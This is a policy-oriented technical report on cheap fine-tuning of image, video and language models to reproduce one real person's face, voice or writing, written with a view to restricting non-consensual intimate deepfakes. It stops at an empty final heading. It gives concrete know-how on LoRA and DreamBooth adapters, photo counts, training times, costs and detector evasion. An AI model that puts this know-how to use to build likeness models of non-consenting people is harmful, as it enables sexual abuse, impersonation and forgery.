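# Restricting cheap fine-tuning that targets one specific real person

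## What it means to train a model on one person

A general AI model can draw faces or write letters without imitating anyone in particular. Further training on a small collection of one person's photos, recordings or writings turns it into a likeness model, which produces that person's face, voice or prose on request. Some people make likeness models of themselves, but others make them of people who never agreed to it, often to produce non-consensual intimate images. These are sexual or nude images of a real person, including synthetic ones, made or shared without that person's consent. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted almost 35,000 downloadable models of identifiable people, most of them on a single sharing site. Many had labels that suggested sexual use.

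Proposals to restrict the practice differ mainly in where they would apply the restriction, and the options follow from how the technique works.

### Base models and who holds the weights

Models of this kind are networks of simple calculating units. Each connection between two units has a weight, a number that sets the strength of the connection, and a large model has billions of weights. Training means running examples through the network, measuring the error in its output, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce that error.

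The first round of training is the expensive one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes developers feeding in billions or trillions of pictures, texts or sounds for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It puts the cost of building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a base model. Someone who wants to add one more face starts from this model, whose weights already hold, spread across the whole network, what a face looks like from the side, how light falls on skin and how an English sentence runs.

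Anyone who has the weights has the model, so it matters a great deal who can get them. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders cannot touch at all to models whose weights, code and training data are free to everyone. For likeness models the important divide runs through the middle of that scale. With hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and the customer sends requests and receives outputs. Some companies also sell hosted fine-tuning, in which the customer uploads data and the company's servers do the training. An open-weight model, by contrast, is a file that anyone can download, run and alter, and the developer has no part in what happens next. (Most developers who publish weights keep their training data and code to themselves, which is why "open-weight" is more accurate than "open source".)

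A company that hosts a model can refuse a request, filter the output, close an account, or fix a fault for every customer at once. None of these controls works on a downloaded copy. The user can remove the filter and keep the old version when the developer releases a safer one, and the developer can't recall the weights. Bengio and colleagues note that deleting a model from hosting sites creates a real barrier for casual users, but that determined users find a copy elsewhere. Downloadable weights also let researchers inspect a model, speakers of a minority language adapt it, and people work on private data without sending it to a company.

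Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues put the gap at less than a year, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts it at only several months. Even a wider gap would do little to shrink the problem for faces, because an open model that already draws a convincing portrait gets no worse when a better closed model appears.

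### Fine-tuning and the adapter

Fine-tuning continues a base model's training on a small, chosen dataset, starting from the model's existing weights. Full fine-tuning can change every weight. This takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold the whole model along with working figures for each weight, and a lot of storage, because the result is a second model as large as the first. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion weights, and each fully fine-tuned version takes up 350 gigabytes.

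Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft found a way around this in *LoRA* (2021), short for low-rank adaptation. They started from earlier evidence that the change a model needs to learn a new task is far simpler than the model itself, and asked how few numbers could describe that change.

Most weights sit in matrices, rectangular tables of numbers that multiply the signal as it passes through the network. Take one such matrix, W, with d rows and k columns. LoRA freezes W and trains a correction to it:

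W becomes W + BA

B has d rows but only r columns, and A has only r rows but k columns, where r is the rank. Their product is a table of the same shape as W, so it can be added to W entry by entry. At rank 1, B is a single column and A a single row, and every row of the product is a multiple of A. At rank 16, the product is the sum of sixteen such tables. The correction can therefore change every entry in W, but only in patterns that sixteen column-and-row pairs can produce.

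Full fine-tuning of a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix may change all 9,437,184 of its entries. At rank 16, B and A have 3,072 × 16 = 49,152 entries each, which makes 98,304 trained values, or about 1 percent of the full matrix. For a d × k matrix, rank r gives r(d + k) trained values instead of d × k, so doubling the rank doubles that number. Each matrix that the user chooses to adapt gets its own B and A, and all these pairs together make up the adapter.

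Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves exactly like the base model. For each batch of examples, the computer measures the error and adjusts A and B but leaves W unchanged. In practice, a constant also scales the correction, but it does not affect the count.

Hu and colleagues adapted only some of GPT-3's matrices, at rank 4, and cut the file for each new version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The memory needed for training fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. A hundred adapted versions and the base model they share take up about 354 gigabytes, while a hundred full copies would take up 35 terabytes. To switch versions, the computer subtracts one version's BA and adds another's.

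*LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, found that carefully set-up LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets but fell behind when the dataset held more than the adapter could store. The experiments used language models, so the results may not hold for image models, but a folder of photos of one face is a very small dataset. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80 percent of the models tagged "Celebrity" on the largest model-sharing site were LoRA adapters. According to the guides they cite, training one takes about 20 photos and 15 minutes on a consumer computer.

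An adapter produces a person's likeness only when combined with the base model it was trained on, which may be unable to draw that person by itself. Deleting an adapter removes one likeness without affecting other users of the base model, so adapters give regulators a fairly precise target. But adapters can be copied quickly between machines, and a user can permanently add BA to W and save the sum, which leaves no separate adapter file to find.

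### Impersonation and profiling

People train models on a single person with two aims. One is impersonation, which means producing output that passes for the person, such as a photo they never posed for, a sentence in their voice or an email in their style. The usual word for this is "deepfake", but Bengio and colleagues define a deepfake as AI-generated audio or visual content that shows people saying or doing things they never said or did, which excludes forged writing.

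Profiling means using a model to learn about a person from what they have written or done. The user may ask the model to infer facts the person never disclosed, such as their age, their health or the town they live in, or to predict what the person will buy, whom they will vote for, or which request they would find hard to refuse.

The same fine-tuned language model can be used for both impersonation and profiling. Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on a colleague's messages until it answers much as the colleague would. Sending out an answer under the colleague's name is impersonation, while reading it in private to see how the colleague would take a piece of news is profiling. Impersonation is easier to restrict, because a forged message or picture normally reaches somebody who can complain about it. A profile may never leave the computer of the person who wanted it, so a rule that takes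 effect on publication won't cover it.

### Uses with consent

The same technique has ordinary uses. People train image models on photos of themselves to get portraits. An actor can agree to a digital double for a film, and a novelist can fine-tune a language model on their earlier books and use it for drafting.

The best-documented use is medical. Apple's Personal Voice, a feature for people at risk of losing their speech, builds a synthetic version of the user's voice on their own phone, tablet or computer. In the original version, according to Apple, the user read 150 sentences aloud and the device fine-tuned a speech model overnight. In a test with 44 speakers, listeners rated the quality of the synthetic voices 3.68 out of 5, against 3.85 for the real recordings. Apple says the current version needs ten phrases and less than a minute. Some systems now clone a voice without training.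 In *The tongue may not move, but the voice will*, Dange, Rao and colleagues (2026) used one to clone the voices of 26 cancer patients before tongue surgery, from recordings of roughly 30 to 60 seconds. In *Banking on My Voice*, a person with motor neurone disease describes hearing "the vibrant vocal identity I thought I had lost" again after a commercial service rebuilt their speech from a short clip that predated the illness.

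These cases make a restriction hard to draft because the privacy that protects a patient also protects an abuser. Apple's feature trains on the device and the hospital's system ran offline, both to keep anyone else from getting the voice. A stalker with a home computer has the same privacy. A rule that confined all such training to monitored company servers would remove that privacy for patients as well as stalkers.

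Consent checks have a similar problem. A service can ask the speaker to read aloud sentences picked at random on the spot, which makes it hard to clone someone from old clips. Apple's Personal Voice uses random sentences, although Apple presents them as recording material, not as a safeguard. But in *Banking on My Voice*, the speaker needed an old clip because their healthy voice was gone.

Each patient in the study by Dange and colleagues signed a consent form that covered the recording, the cloning and the later use of the clone. A restriction has to depend on the information such a form records: who the subject is, whether they agreed, and to what. An actor who agrees to a digital double for one film has not agreed to its use in an advertisement. The weights don't contain this information, so two adapters of the same face can be identical files even if the subject consented to only one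 of them.

### The chain from photo to use

A likeness model normally passes through six links, and different people are in a position to act at each.

| Link | What happens | Who could intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Source photos or text | Someone gathers pictures, recordings or writing of the person | The person, by limiting or altering what they post, and the platforms that hold it |
| Base model | A developer trains a general model and releases it | The developer, through the choice of training data and the terms of release |
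| Training run | Someone fine-tunes the base model on the material | The company, if its servers do the work; on a home computer, only the user |
| Finished adapter | The file exists, perhaps on one disk | Lawmakers and courts, by making its creation or possession an offence |
| Sharing | The maker uploads the file or passes it on | Model-sharing sites, and the search engines and payment firms that bring them visitors and money |
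| Use | Someone generates images, speech or text, and may publish them | Generation apps, social platforms, police and courts |

Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, drew a wider map of the technologies behind AI-made intimate images alone. It has eleven categories, including training datasets, app stores, advertising platforms, cloud hosts and payment processors. They argue that campaigns and laws target one technology at a time without considering the rest, so when one app disappears, another soon replaces it. Pressure on a less visible service can still have a large effect. In May 2025, the best-known website for such images, which had more than 650,000 users, shut down permanently after a service provider cut it off.

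Nearly everything on that map has an operator who can receive a complaint or a court order. But a training run on a home computer has no operator apart from the person doing the training, so outsiders have to act earlier, on the photos and the base model, or later, on the resulting file and its outputs. Some routes also skip links. Reference conditioning, which gives a model a photo or recording to copy when it is used, needs neither a training run nor an adapter, and a maker who keeps the adapter never reaches the sharing link. Hawkins and colleagues could count only public models, and they expect that many more are on private machines or circulate in closed groups.

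## Training an image or video model on one face

The open-weight image models that people adapt to a single face are diffusion models. They produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it in stages, guided by a written description. Adapting one to a new face repeats its original training procedure with a handful of photos and one new word that stands for the person.

### How a diffusion model learns a face

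Most of these models work on a compressed version of each photo rather than its pixels. An encoder turns the photo into a smaller grid of numbers, z, and a decoder turns such grids back into pictures. Training then repeats five steps.

1. The computer picks a photo, a random noise level t and some random noise ε, and mixes them: z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε. The factors α_t and σ_t set the proportions. At a low noise level the photo looks slightly grainy, and at a high one almost nothing of it is left.
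2. It converts a caption into a list of numbers, c. The caption has the form "a photo of [V] person", where [V] stands for the identifying word, a rare string of letters with little meaning of its own.
3. From z_t, t and c, the model predicts the noise that went into the mix. The prediction is ε_θ(z_t, t, c), where θ stands for the model's weights.
4. The computer calculates the loss, which is the squared difference between the real noise and the prediction: L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖².
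5. It adjusts the trainable weights slightly to lower the loss, then starts again with another photo, noise level and noise sample.

(Many newer models predict a mixture of noise and image instead of the noise alone, but the loop is the same.)

The word [V] becomes linked to the face because noise hides the photo during training, even though nothing in the loss refers to faces. When only a faint outline is left, the best the model can do before fine-tuning is predict an average person, so its error is large. The error shrinks if [V] shifts the prediction towards this particular person. After enough steps, the model can generate that face from pure noise when the prompt includes [V]. The other words in a caption keep their old meanings, so the user can ask for the person in places and poses that weren't in the photos.

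The ordinary noun after the identifying word also matters, because it connects the new face to what the model has already learned about people. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022) introduced this form of caption in *DreamBooth* and tested the noun's effect on five subjects. The generated images scored 0.744 for visual similarity to the real subject with the correct noun, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none.

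Training on so few pictures has a side effect, which Ruiz and colleagues call language drift. The model gradually loses the rest of the category, so that a request for "a dog" brings up the one dog in the photos. With a face, strangers in the picture would start to look like the target. To prevent this, they added a second term to the loss:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² + λ‖ε′ − ε_θ(z′_t′, t′, c′)‖²

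Here z′ is a picture that the base model drew before training from a caption c′ without the identifying word, such as "a person". The term penalises the model for losing the ability to draw such pictures, and λ sets the penalty's weight. In a test on 15 subjects, the similarity between random members of the category and the specific subject fell from 0.664 without the term to 0.493 with it, which means less drift. The similarity between pictures of the subject and the subject itself also fell slightly, from 0.712 to 0.684. Drift is less serious with adapters, because removing the adapter restores all the other faces.

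### From one learned word to video adapters

*An Image is Worth One Word* (Gal, Alaluf and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first method of this kind, Textual Inversion. It kept the image model's weights fixed and trained only the list of numbers that represents the new word. Training needed three to five images and about two hours on two data-centre graphics cards. The method could put a particular teapot or toy into new scenes, but it often got the exact shape wrong. Gal and colleagues acknowledged that personalised models could help someone forge pictures of people who are not public figures, but judged that theirs did not preserve identity well enough for this to be a concern.

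DreamBooth made that judgement out of date the same month, August 2022. It trained the weights of the image model itself. It also used three to five images, but took about five minutes on one data-centre chip. When Ruiz and colleagues asked 72 people which method better reproduced the subject, they chose DreamBooth in 68 percent of comparisons and Textual Inversion in 22 percent. All 30 subjects in the test images were objects or animals.

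People soon applied DreamBooth to faces. Stability AI had released an open-weight image model that August. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that sexual misuse of the model at first centred on celebrities, but that once DreamBooth software reached the public in September, a few social media or yearbook pictures were enough to target anybody. Each DreamBooth model was still a full copy of the base model, so people now usually combine the method with LoRA, keeping DreamBooth's captions and loss but training only an adapter.

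Base models then got larger. An open image model with 12 billion parameters (another word for weights) came out in August 2024, and Hawkins and colleagues found that uploads of likeness models jumped that month. By December, 44 percent of the new adapters for it on the largest sharing site depicted an identifiable person. Adapting a model this large used to be expensive, and they attribute the growth in likeness models mainly to cheap adapter training.

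Video models followed in 2025 and 2026. Kamachee and colleagues compare today's open video models to image models in 2022, and find that a few open-weight families account for most of the sexual video models and clips in the communities they searched. Training a video model on a face is harder in one respect, because still photos contain no movement, and a model trained on stills can lose some of its ability to animate them.

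Pinon, Orsini and colleagues (2026), in *One Image Is Enough*, avoided this problem using a single photo. Their 14-billion-parameter base model can already animate a person from one picture by following a sequence of body poses, but the face looks less like the person as the body turns. They had an image model draw the person in five of the required poses, with eight attempts at each, and a face-recognition program chose the attempt closest to the original photo. They then turned each chosen picture into a motionless clip with a fixed pose and trained an adapter on the clips. Because the instructions for those clips also specified no movement, the adapter learned the person's appearance without losing the ability to produce motion. When the system animated one person with another person's movements, the face-match score rose from 0.431 to 0.571.

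On a set of dance videos, the invented pictures gave a face-match score of 0.617, about the same as the 0.615 from five real frames of the person. The base model without an adapter scored 0.597, so the gain was small in ordinary conditions. It was larger when the movements came from someone else.

### Photos, minutes and memory

Hawkins and colleagues report that a likeness model can be trained with 20 photos in 15 minutes, using 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. They took the number of photos from model descriptions and from guidance on the sharing site, which suggests 20 to 30, and the time and memory from an online video tutorial. They trained no models themselves, and for ethical reasons they generated no images with the ones they found. Some of the most popular models had used about 200 images. The three figures are therefore what hobbyists say is possible at the low end, and someone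 who wrote a tutorial has a reason to make the process sound easy.

Researchers have timed their own training runs, usually as a slow baseline for a faster method. *DiffLoRA* (2024) reports 1,052 seconds to train an adapter on 85 synthetic pictures of a person, and *LoFA* (2025) reports an hour for the same kind of training, also on synthetic pictures.

| Work | What it trained | Pictures of the subject | Time |
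|---|---|---|---|
| Gal and colleagues, 2022 | One word | 3–5 | About 2 hours |
| Ruiz and colleagues, 2022 | The image model's weights | 3–5 | About 5 minutes |
| *DiffLoRA*, 2024 | Image adapter | 85, synthetic | 17.5 minutes |
| Tutorials in Hawkins and colleagues, 2025 | Image adapter | 20–30 | About 15 minutes |
| *LoFA*, 2025 | Image adapter | 86, synthetic | 1 hour |
| Pinon and colleagues, 2026 | Video adapter | 1 real, 5 synthetic | 9.3 minutes |

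Since DreamBooth, the runs in the table have taken between a few minutes and about an hour, while the models have become many times larger. The runs used different hardware and base models, so the table does not show a trend. In the video system of Pinon and colleagues, generating the five pictures took 9.2 of the 9.3 minutes, and training the adapter took under six seconds.

Some systems don't need any training on the specific person. *LoFA* describes a network that generates an ordinary adapter file directly from one photo in 3.7 seconds. Its adapters scored 0.548 for face similarity, compared with 0.488 for adapters that took an hour to train. The network itself had to be trained on thousands of example adapters, but its developer does that only once for everybody.

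Memory is a tighter limit than time. A model with 12 billion weights takes up 24 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per weight, which fills the largest common gaming cards, so training on such a card requires storing the frozen weights at lower precision. The frozen model also takes up most of the memory when training on video. Pinon and colleagues needed 62 gigabytes at the peak, too much for any ordinary home computer. The frozen model accounted for 70 percent of that, and the adapter with its working figures for 15 percent. But making videos with the finished adapter took under 22 gigabytes, so one person with a data-centre card can train adapters that others use at home.

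Two other video projects show how training requirements vary, though neither trained on a face. *LoRA-Edit* (2025) adapted an open video model to a single 49-frame clip in 100 steps, typically using 20 gigabytes of memory. *Fine-Tuning Open Video Generators for Cinematic Scene Synthesis* (2025) trained an adapter on the look of film scenes for 4,000 steps, which took 3 hours and 12 minutes on one data-centre card.

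People can train an adapter without owning the hardware. According to Kamachee and colleagues, the largest sharing site reported that its users trained 446,000 adapters of all kinds there in 2024. Ren, Zhang and Xia (2026), in *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models*, trained many of their per-person adapters through a commercial service at its recommended settings, so customers need not know how to tune a training run. If a data-centre card rents for three dollars an hour, the 9.3 minutes for a video adapter cost about 47 cents, and the film-scene adapter costs about 10 dollars. Companies that sell training add a margin to these costs.

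### An estimate of the computation

The tutorials' figure of 15 minutes can be checked with arithmetic. The 12-billion-parameter image model divides a photo 512 pixels on each side into 32 × 32 = 1,024 patches and processes each patch as one token, the unit in which it takes in data. The caption adds at most about 500 tokens, for a total of roughly 1,500.

In ordinary training, each token costs about six FLOP per parameter. Two go into making the prediction, two into passing the error back through the layers, and two into working out how each weight should change. An adapter run leaves the base weights frozen and skips the last two, so about four remain. The adapter has so few weights of its own that they hardly count. For 1,000 steps with one photo each:

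12,000,000,000 parameters × 1,500 tokens × 4 × 1,000 steps = 7.2 × 10^16 FLOP

A fast consumer graphics card can sustain perhaps 50 to 100 trillion FLOP per second in this kind of work, well below its advertised peak. At those speeds, the run takes 12 to 24 minutes. If the computer draws 600 watts and electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour, the power costs 4 to 7 cents. Renting a similar card at an assumed 50 cents an hour would cost 10 to 20 cents.

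The estimate could be several times too high or too low. Many users save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which raises the four operations to six and the time to between 18 and 36 minutes. Photos of 1,024 pixels a side contain four times as many patches and roughly triple the total. The true figure could also be lower, because some parts of these models process only the picture or only the caption, so not every token is processed by every parameter. Fewer steps may also be enough. *Meta-LoRA* (2025) found that 375 steps left its baseline adapters short of a good likeness, and settled on 675.

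The tutorials' figure is plausible for a fast card, small pictures and a short run, but a careful user with an older card should expect training to take an hour or more. Either way, the total computation is far below the thresholds in AI laws.

### How close the likeness gets

The usual measure of likeness comes from face recognition. A recognition program turns each face into a list of several hundred numbers, arranged so that photos of the same person give similar lists. The similarity of two faces is the cosine of the angle between their lists, u and v:

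similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Identical lists score 1 and unrelated faces score near 0. Even two real photos of one person score below 1, because lighting, age and expression differ. Scores from different recognition programs or different sets of photos are not on the same scale, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

*Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (Park, Kang and Ahn, 2026) trained adapters for an older open image model on 20 people from a collection of celebrity portraits, using four photos of each. The resulting pictures averaged 0.454, and 97.5 percent of them showed a detectable face. *DiffLoRA* used many more pictures per person but reports 0.396 for its trained adapters, which illustrates that such numbers are of little use for comparing studies.

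Face-recognition scores can also overstate how well an adapter has learned a face. *Meta-LoRA* points out that an adapter may copy the position of the head from a training photo, which raises the score because the pose matches as well as the face. The paper therefore compares each output with other photos of the same person. Famous faces are also a less reliable test, because the base model may already have been trained on them and so have less to learn.

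The largest comparison covers about 300 people. Ren and colleagues trained adapters for three recent open models and compared them with closed models that were given a photo. Adapters improved the likeness for several of the open models, but the results varied more from person to person, and the pictures often looked less realistic. When adapters were combined to show several people together, the faces blended into one another. Most outputs of every method counted as a match at a lenient threshold, and differences between the methods appeared only at a strict one.

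Ren and colleagues work for the company that sells the top-ranked product, so their ranking deserves some caution. The product trains a profile of a person once and then applies it to pictures from closed models, whose weights the customer never sees. With the profile, one closed model's similarity score for new pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.78 and another's from 0.50 to 0.75. If these results hold up, keeping a model's weights private does not by itself prevent someone from applying a trained likeness to its pictures.

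More photos help up to a point. In tests by Ruiz and colleagues, similarity rose from 0.798 with one picture to 0.876 with four for a dog, and from 0.494 to 0.604 for an unusual backpack. Both scores dropped slightly with a fifth. *Personalized Face Super-Resolution with Identity Decoupling and Fitting* (2025), which fine-tuned a model to sharpen blurred faces of ten people, also found the best balance at around five photos. *Diffu-LoRA* (2026) still uses four to seven per face. This limit may come more from the training method than from the photos. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a face-transfer system that takes photos as input without training on the person, improved from 0.467 with one photo to 0.601 with 24. With a single photo, the system could treat a passing detail as part of the person's face, and more photos corrected the error.

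Nearly all these tests use public collections. For *Generating Synthetic Data via Augmentations for Improved Facial Resemblance*, Ulusan and Kiefer (2025) instead asked ten volunteers for casual photos of themselves in different places, and got 3 to 15 from each. They trained on one 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card. They had more problems than the benchmarks suggest. Low-resolution photos produced blurred faces, and the model also learned other features the photos shared, such as the colours and lighting of a set of Polaroids. They could use a face-recognition score to reject obvious failures but not to rank the good results, because it barely distinguished between people who look very alike.

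Ulusan and Kiefer also noticed that when a volunteer had supplied three photos or fewer, strangers often accepted the generated portraits as accurate, while people who knew the volunteer found them poor. A small set of photos can misrepresent someone in ways that only an acquaintance can recognize. The researchers also showed portraits to 97 office workers and students, most of them over 45. Few spotted the generated pictures unless told to look. Even the 77 who said they regularly notice AI images were almost evenly split over a genuine studio photo.

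Because of the same problem, Ren and colleagues let only the subjects themselves, or people who knew them, judge the pictures of ten consenting participants. The judges made about 1,000 comparisons and scored likeness together with realism and how well each picture followed the request, so the result does not measure how often a relative would be fooled. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Governing the likeness*, a project that ran from April 2023 to September 2024, planned an experiment on how people perceive strangers' faces in pictures from models trained on volunteers.

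*Coincidental Generation* (2023) offers a way to think about the disagreement. A portrait might count as a likeness if any viewer accepts it, or only if the viewer who knows the person best does. The right standard depends on what is at stake. When a fake nude circulates in a school, classmates judge it, and they know the face well. When a fake reaches an employer or thousands of strangers online, the more lenient standard applies, and two or three photos may be enough to meet it.

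## Training a language model to imitate or profile one person

Fine-tuning can teach a language model to imitate someone's writing, much as it can teach an image model to reproduce a face. But a language model can also imitate a person without any change to its weights if the request includes pages of that person's writing, a method called prompting. Prompting needs no adapter and leaves no trained file, so the value of restricting fine-tuning depends on how much better fine-tuned models are than prompted ones.

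### What changes in the model

A language model writes one token at a time, and in text a token is a word or part of a word. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, then picks one of the likelier ones. To fine-tune it on someone's texts, the computer checks what probability the model gave to each token the person actually wrote, and adjusts the weights to raise that probability. The loss for one text is

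L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1})

where y_t is the person's token at position t, x is any instruction that came before the text, and the sum covers every token. The loss would be zero if the model had been certain of every word. Each word with a low probability adds to it.

Training on one person's writing most obviously changes the model's word choice. If someone signs off with "cheers" where most people write "kind regards", "cheers" becomes more probable. Rhythm changes too, because punctuation marks are tokens, and training on short sentences makes an early full stop more likely. The training formula doesn't separate style from content, so the model also picks up opinions. If someone's messages always complain about the trains, a complaint becomes the likely continuation of any sentence about trains. The model learns the person's usual conclusions, but these may be little help on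 a subject the texts never mention.

Researchers who want a model to learn mainly the person's style put the content in the training input. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, had a model describe what happens in each passage of a novelist's books, then trained a model to produce each passage from its description. Because the description supplies the events, the model mostly has to learn the wording. Chakravorty (2026), in *Small Is Enough*, made machine paraphrases of a scientist's paragraphs and trained adapters to turn each paraphrase back into the original.

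Deng (2026), in *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory*, trained a separate adapter for each of 50 fiction writers and measured how it changed the model's probabilities. On passages left out of the training, the adapters raised the log-probability of the author's real next token by 0.473 on average, which multiplies the probability by e^0.473, or about 1.6. Deng also tested retrieval, in which a search program adds relevant passages from the person's past writing to the prompt. Retrieval raised the log-probability by only 0.060, a factor of 1.06. On a second base model, however, the adapters' advantage over retrieval or no history at all was only 0.003, which Deng attributes to that model's heavier training as an assistant.

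### How researchers judge an imitation

The main automatic tests come from forensic linguistics. An attribution classifier picks the most likely author of a text from a list of candidates, and a verification classifier decides whether two texts have the same author. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, trained both kinds on news reports, work emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 people. On genuine texts, the verification classifiers were right 88 to 91 percent of the time, and the attribution classifiers put the real author among their top five guesses 80 to 96 percent of the time.

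These classifiers respond to subject matter as well as style. If a reporter always covers one industry, a classifier can easily attribute a report on that industry to them, even if someone else wrote it. Wang and colleagues tested for this by having models write from a summary, with no sample of the target author's writing. For news reports, the classifiers still ranked the target author in the top five in 84 to 88 percent of cases.

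AI detectors test whether a text passes as human, which it can do without resembling the writing of the person it imitates. Blind human judges can test resemblance, but only if they know how the author writes. A novelist's style is public, so Chakrabarty and colleagues could show their readers a genuine passage for comparison. For a private person, the best judges would be friends and colleagues.

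### Novelists with a whole body of work

Chakrabarty and colleagues compared AI imitations of 50 well-known authors, including Nobel and Booker prize winners, with imitations by 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes. For each author, three of the writers received a brief with 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the style and a detailed account of what the new passage should cover in up to 450 words. They were paid $75 a passage and had no time limit. Three commercial models from 2024 received the same brief as a prompt. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human passage and one AI passage.

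For the fine-tuning test, the researchers bought the complete works of 30 living authors from the list and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, leaving out the original passages behind the briefs. They then fine-tuned one of the three commercial models separately on each author's work, using its developer's paid service. The developer could have screened the uploaded books. Each fine-tuned model wrote one new passage, which the researchers paired with each of the three human attempts, giving another 90 pairs.

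The judges were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated readers from an online recruitment service. None of them knew which passages came from a machine. They made 10,920 choices in all, picking the better-written passage in some comparisons and the one closer to the author's style in others.

The published results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that judges chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. If p is the share of comparisons that the AI won, then

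odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

The squaring makes the published figures look more dramatic than the underlying shares. The trained writers' odds ratio of 8.16 for style after fine-tuning means that they chose the AI passage 74 percent of the time. Chakrabarty and colleagues give the shares for fine-tuning, and those for prompting follow from their odds ratios:

| Judges and question | AI preferred after prompting | AI preferred after fine-tuning |
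|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

Fine-tuning reversed the trained writers' preference on both style and quality. Before fine-tuning, general readers had no preference on style and slightly preferred the prompted AI passages for quality. Fine-tuning made them favor the AI more. General readers agreed little with one another about individual passages, so their figures are averages over varied tastes. On style, the fine-tuned models won more than half the comparisons for 29 of the 30 authors.

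Much of the improvement seems to come from losing machine-like habits. A commercial detector flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages but only 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. The trained writers tended to reject the prompted passages that the detector scored as most machine-like, and the density of clichés explained about 16 percent of that tendency. After fine-tuning, clichés explained almost none of it.

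In one study, fine-tuning a model and generating 100,000 words, roughly a novel's length, cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. At the study's rates, a trained writer would earn about $25,000 for that many words. The AI figure excludes the human work of turning short passages into a coherent book.

Imitations were no better for authors with more text to train on, but the study didn't test small amounts of writing. At $25 per million tokens, the bills imply roughly 1 to 11 million tokens of training per author, and even the low end amounts to several books. The result therefore doesn't show whether a few hundred emails would be enough to imitate someone.

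The comparison also favours fine-tuning in some ways. The prompting results pool three models, while the fine-tuning results come from one model and a single passage per author. Newer models may do better from a prompt alone. The base models had probably learned something about these famous authors before fine-tuning, which wouldn't be true of a private person.

Judges compared the AI's imitation with another imitator's, never with the author's own writing, so the study doesn't show how often readers would accept the AI's output as genuine. But Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New Yorker* report in which even accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned models' imitations from human writing.

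### Ordinary people with fewer samples

Wang and colleagues left out fine-tuning because they judged that most people have too few writing samples for it. Instead, they gave six models five texts by the target and a summary of the new text to write. How well the models imitated the target depended heavily on the kind of writing. The figures below are for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators in the test. Brackets show its results when it was given only the summary.

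| Kind of text | Verified as the same author | Author in the top five guesses | Passed an AI detector, with samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| News reports | 97% (94%) | 92% (88%) | 20% |
| Work emails | 96% (86%) | 60% (29%) | 54% |
| Forum posts | 66% (53%) | 36% (19%) | 21% |
| Blogs | 21% (10%) | 44% (20%) | 19% |

The news scores were nearly as high without samples, so they mostly reflect the subject matter. Samples helped more with emails, where the share of texts with the right author in the top five doubled and about half the imitations passed the detector. A forger who has five real emails may therefore not need to train anything. The imitations of blogs and forum posts often had a generic tone, and raising the number of samples from two to ten made little difference. Wang and colleagues used no human judges, so the scores don't show whether a colleague would notice the forgery.

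Fine-tuning doesn't reliably close this gap. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) had nine open-weight models reply to social media posts in the style of particular users. They then used a classifier to distinguish these replies from human ones, a task where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Adding ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 2 to 6 percentage points, and retrieving relevant posts lowered it by a further 2 to 10. Fine-tuning had mixed effects and made some models easier to detect. Even after these improvements, the classifier was right 70 to 80 percent of the time.

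Pagan and colleagues fine-tuned on all users together, so their result doesn't show what an adapter for one person could do. They also used their classifier to detect machine-written text rather than to recognize an individual's style. Human readers may be easier to fool than a classifier. In *When Detection Fails* (2025), participants distinguished human from AI-written tweets with 61.2 percent accuracy when the AI tweets came from a base model, and 53.9 percent when they came from a fine-tuned model. That model was also trained to imitate social media writing in general rather than one person's.

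Chakravorty trained adapters on 414 paragraphs of one person's scientific prose, using a laptop's graphics chip. The adapters rewrote machine paraphrases, and five AI judges rated the results 22 percent less machine-like than the paraphrases. The rewrites hardly took on the author's style. A classifier trained to separate the author's paragraphs from machine paraphrases gave the rewritten text a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the author's. Measures such as sentence length and comma use barely moved towards the author's habits. A model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as one with 0.5 billion. This is only one case, and some of the source papers had co-authors, so the "personal" style may have been a blend.

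Some datasets have too little text per person for individual training. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) had only about five abstracts per author, so it trained its adapter baseline on all the authors together and included three samples from the target author in the prompt.

That leaves a wide gap between a few hundred paragraphs and a shelf of books, a range that includes columnists and people with ten years of saved email. Deng's fiction writers offer some evidence about people who aren't famous novelists. An AI judge preferred the adapters' writing to the retrieval system's in about 60 percent of blind comparisons, but a judge model from another company preferred it in only 46 percent, so the benefit of training for such people remains uncertain.

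### Simulating a person's answers

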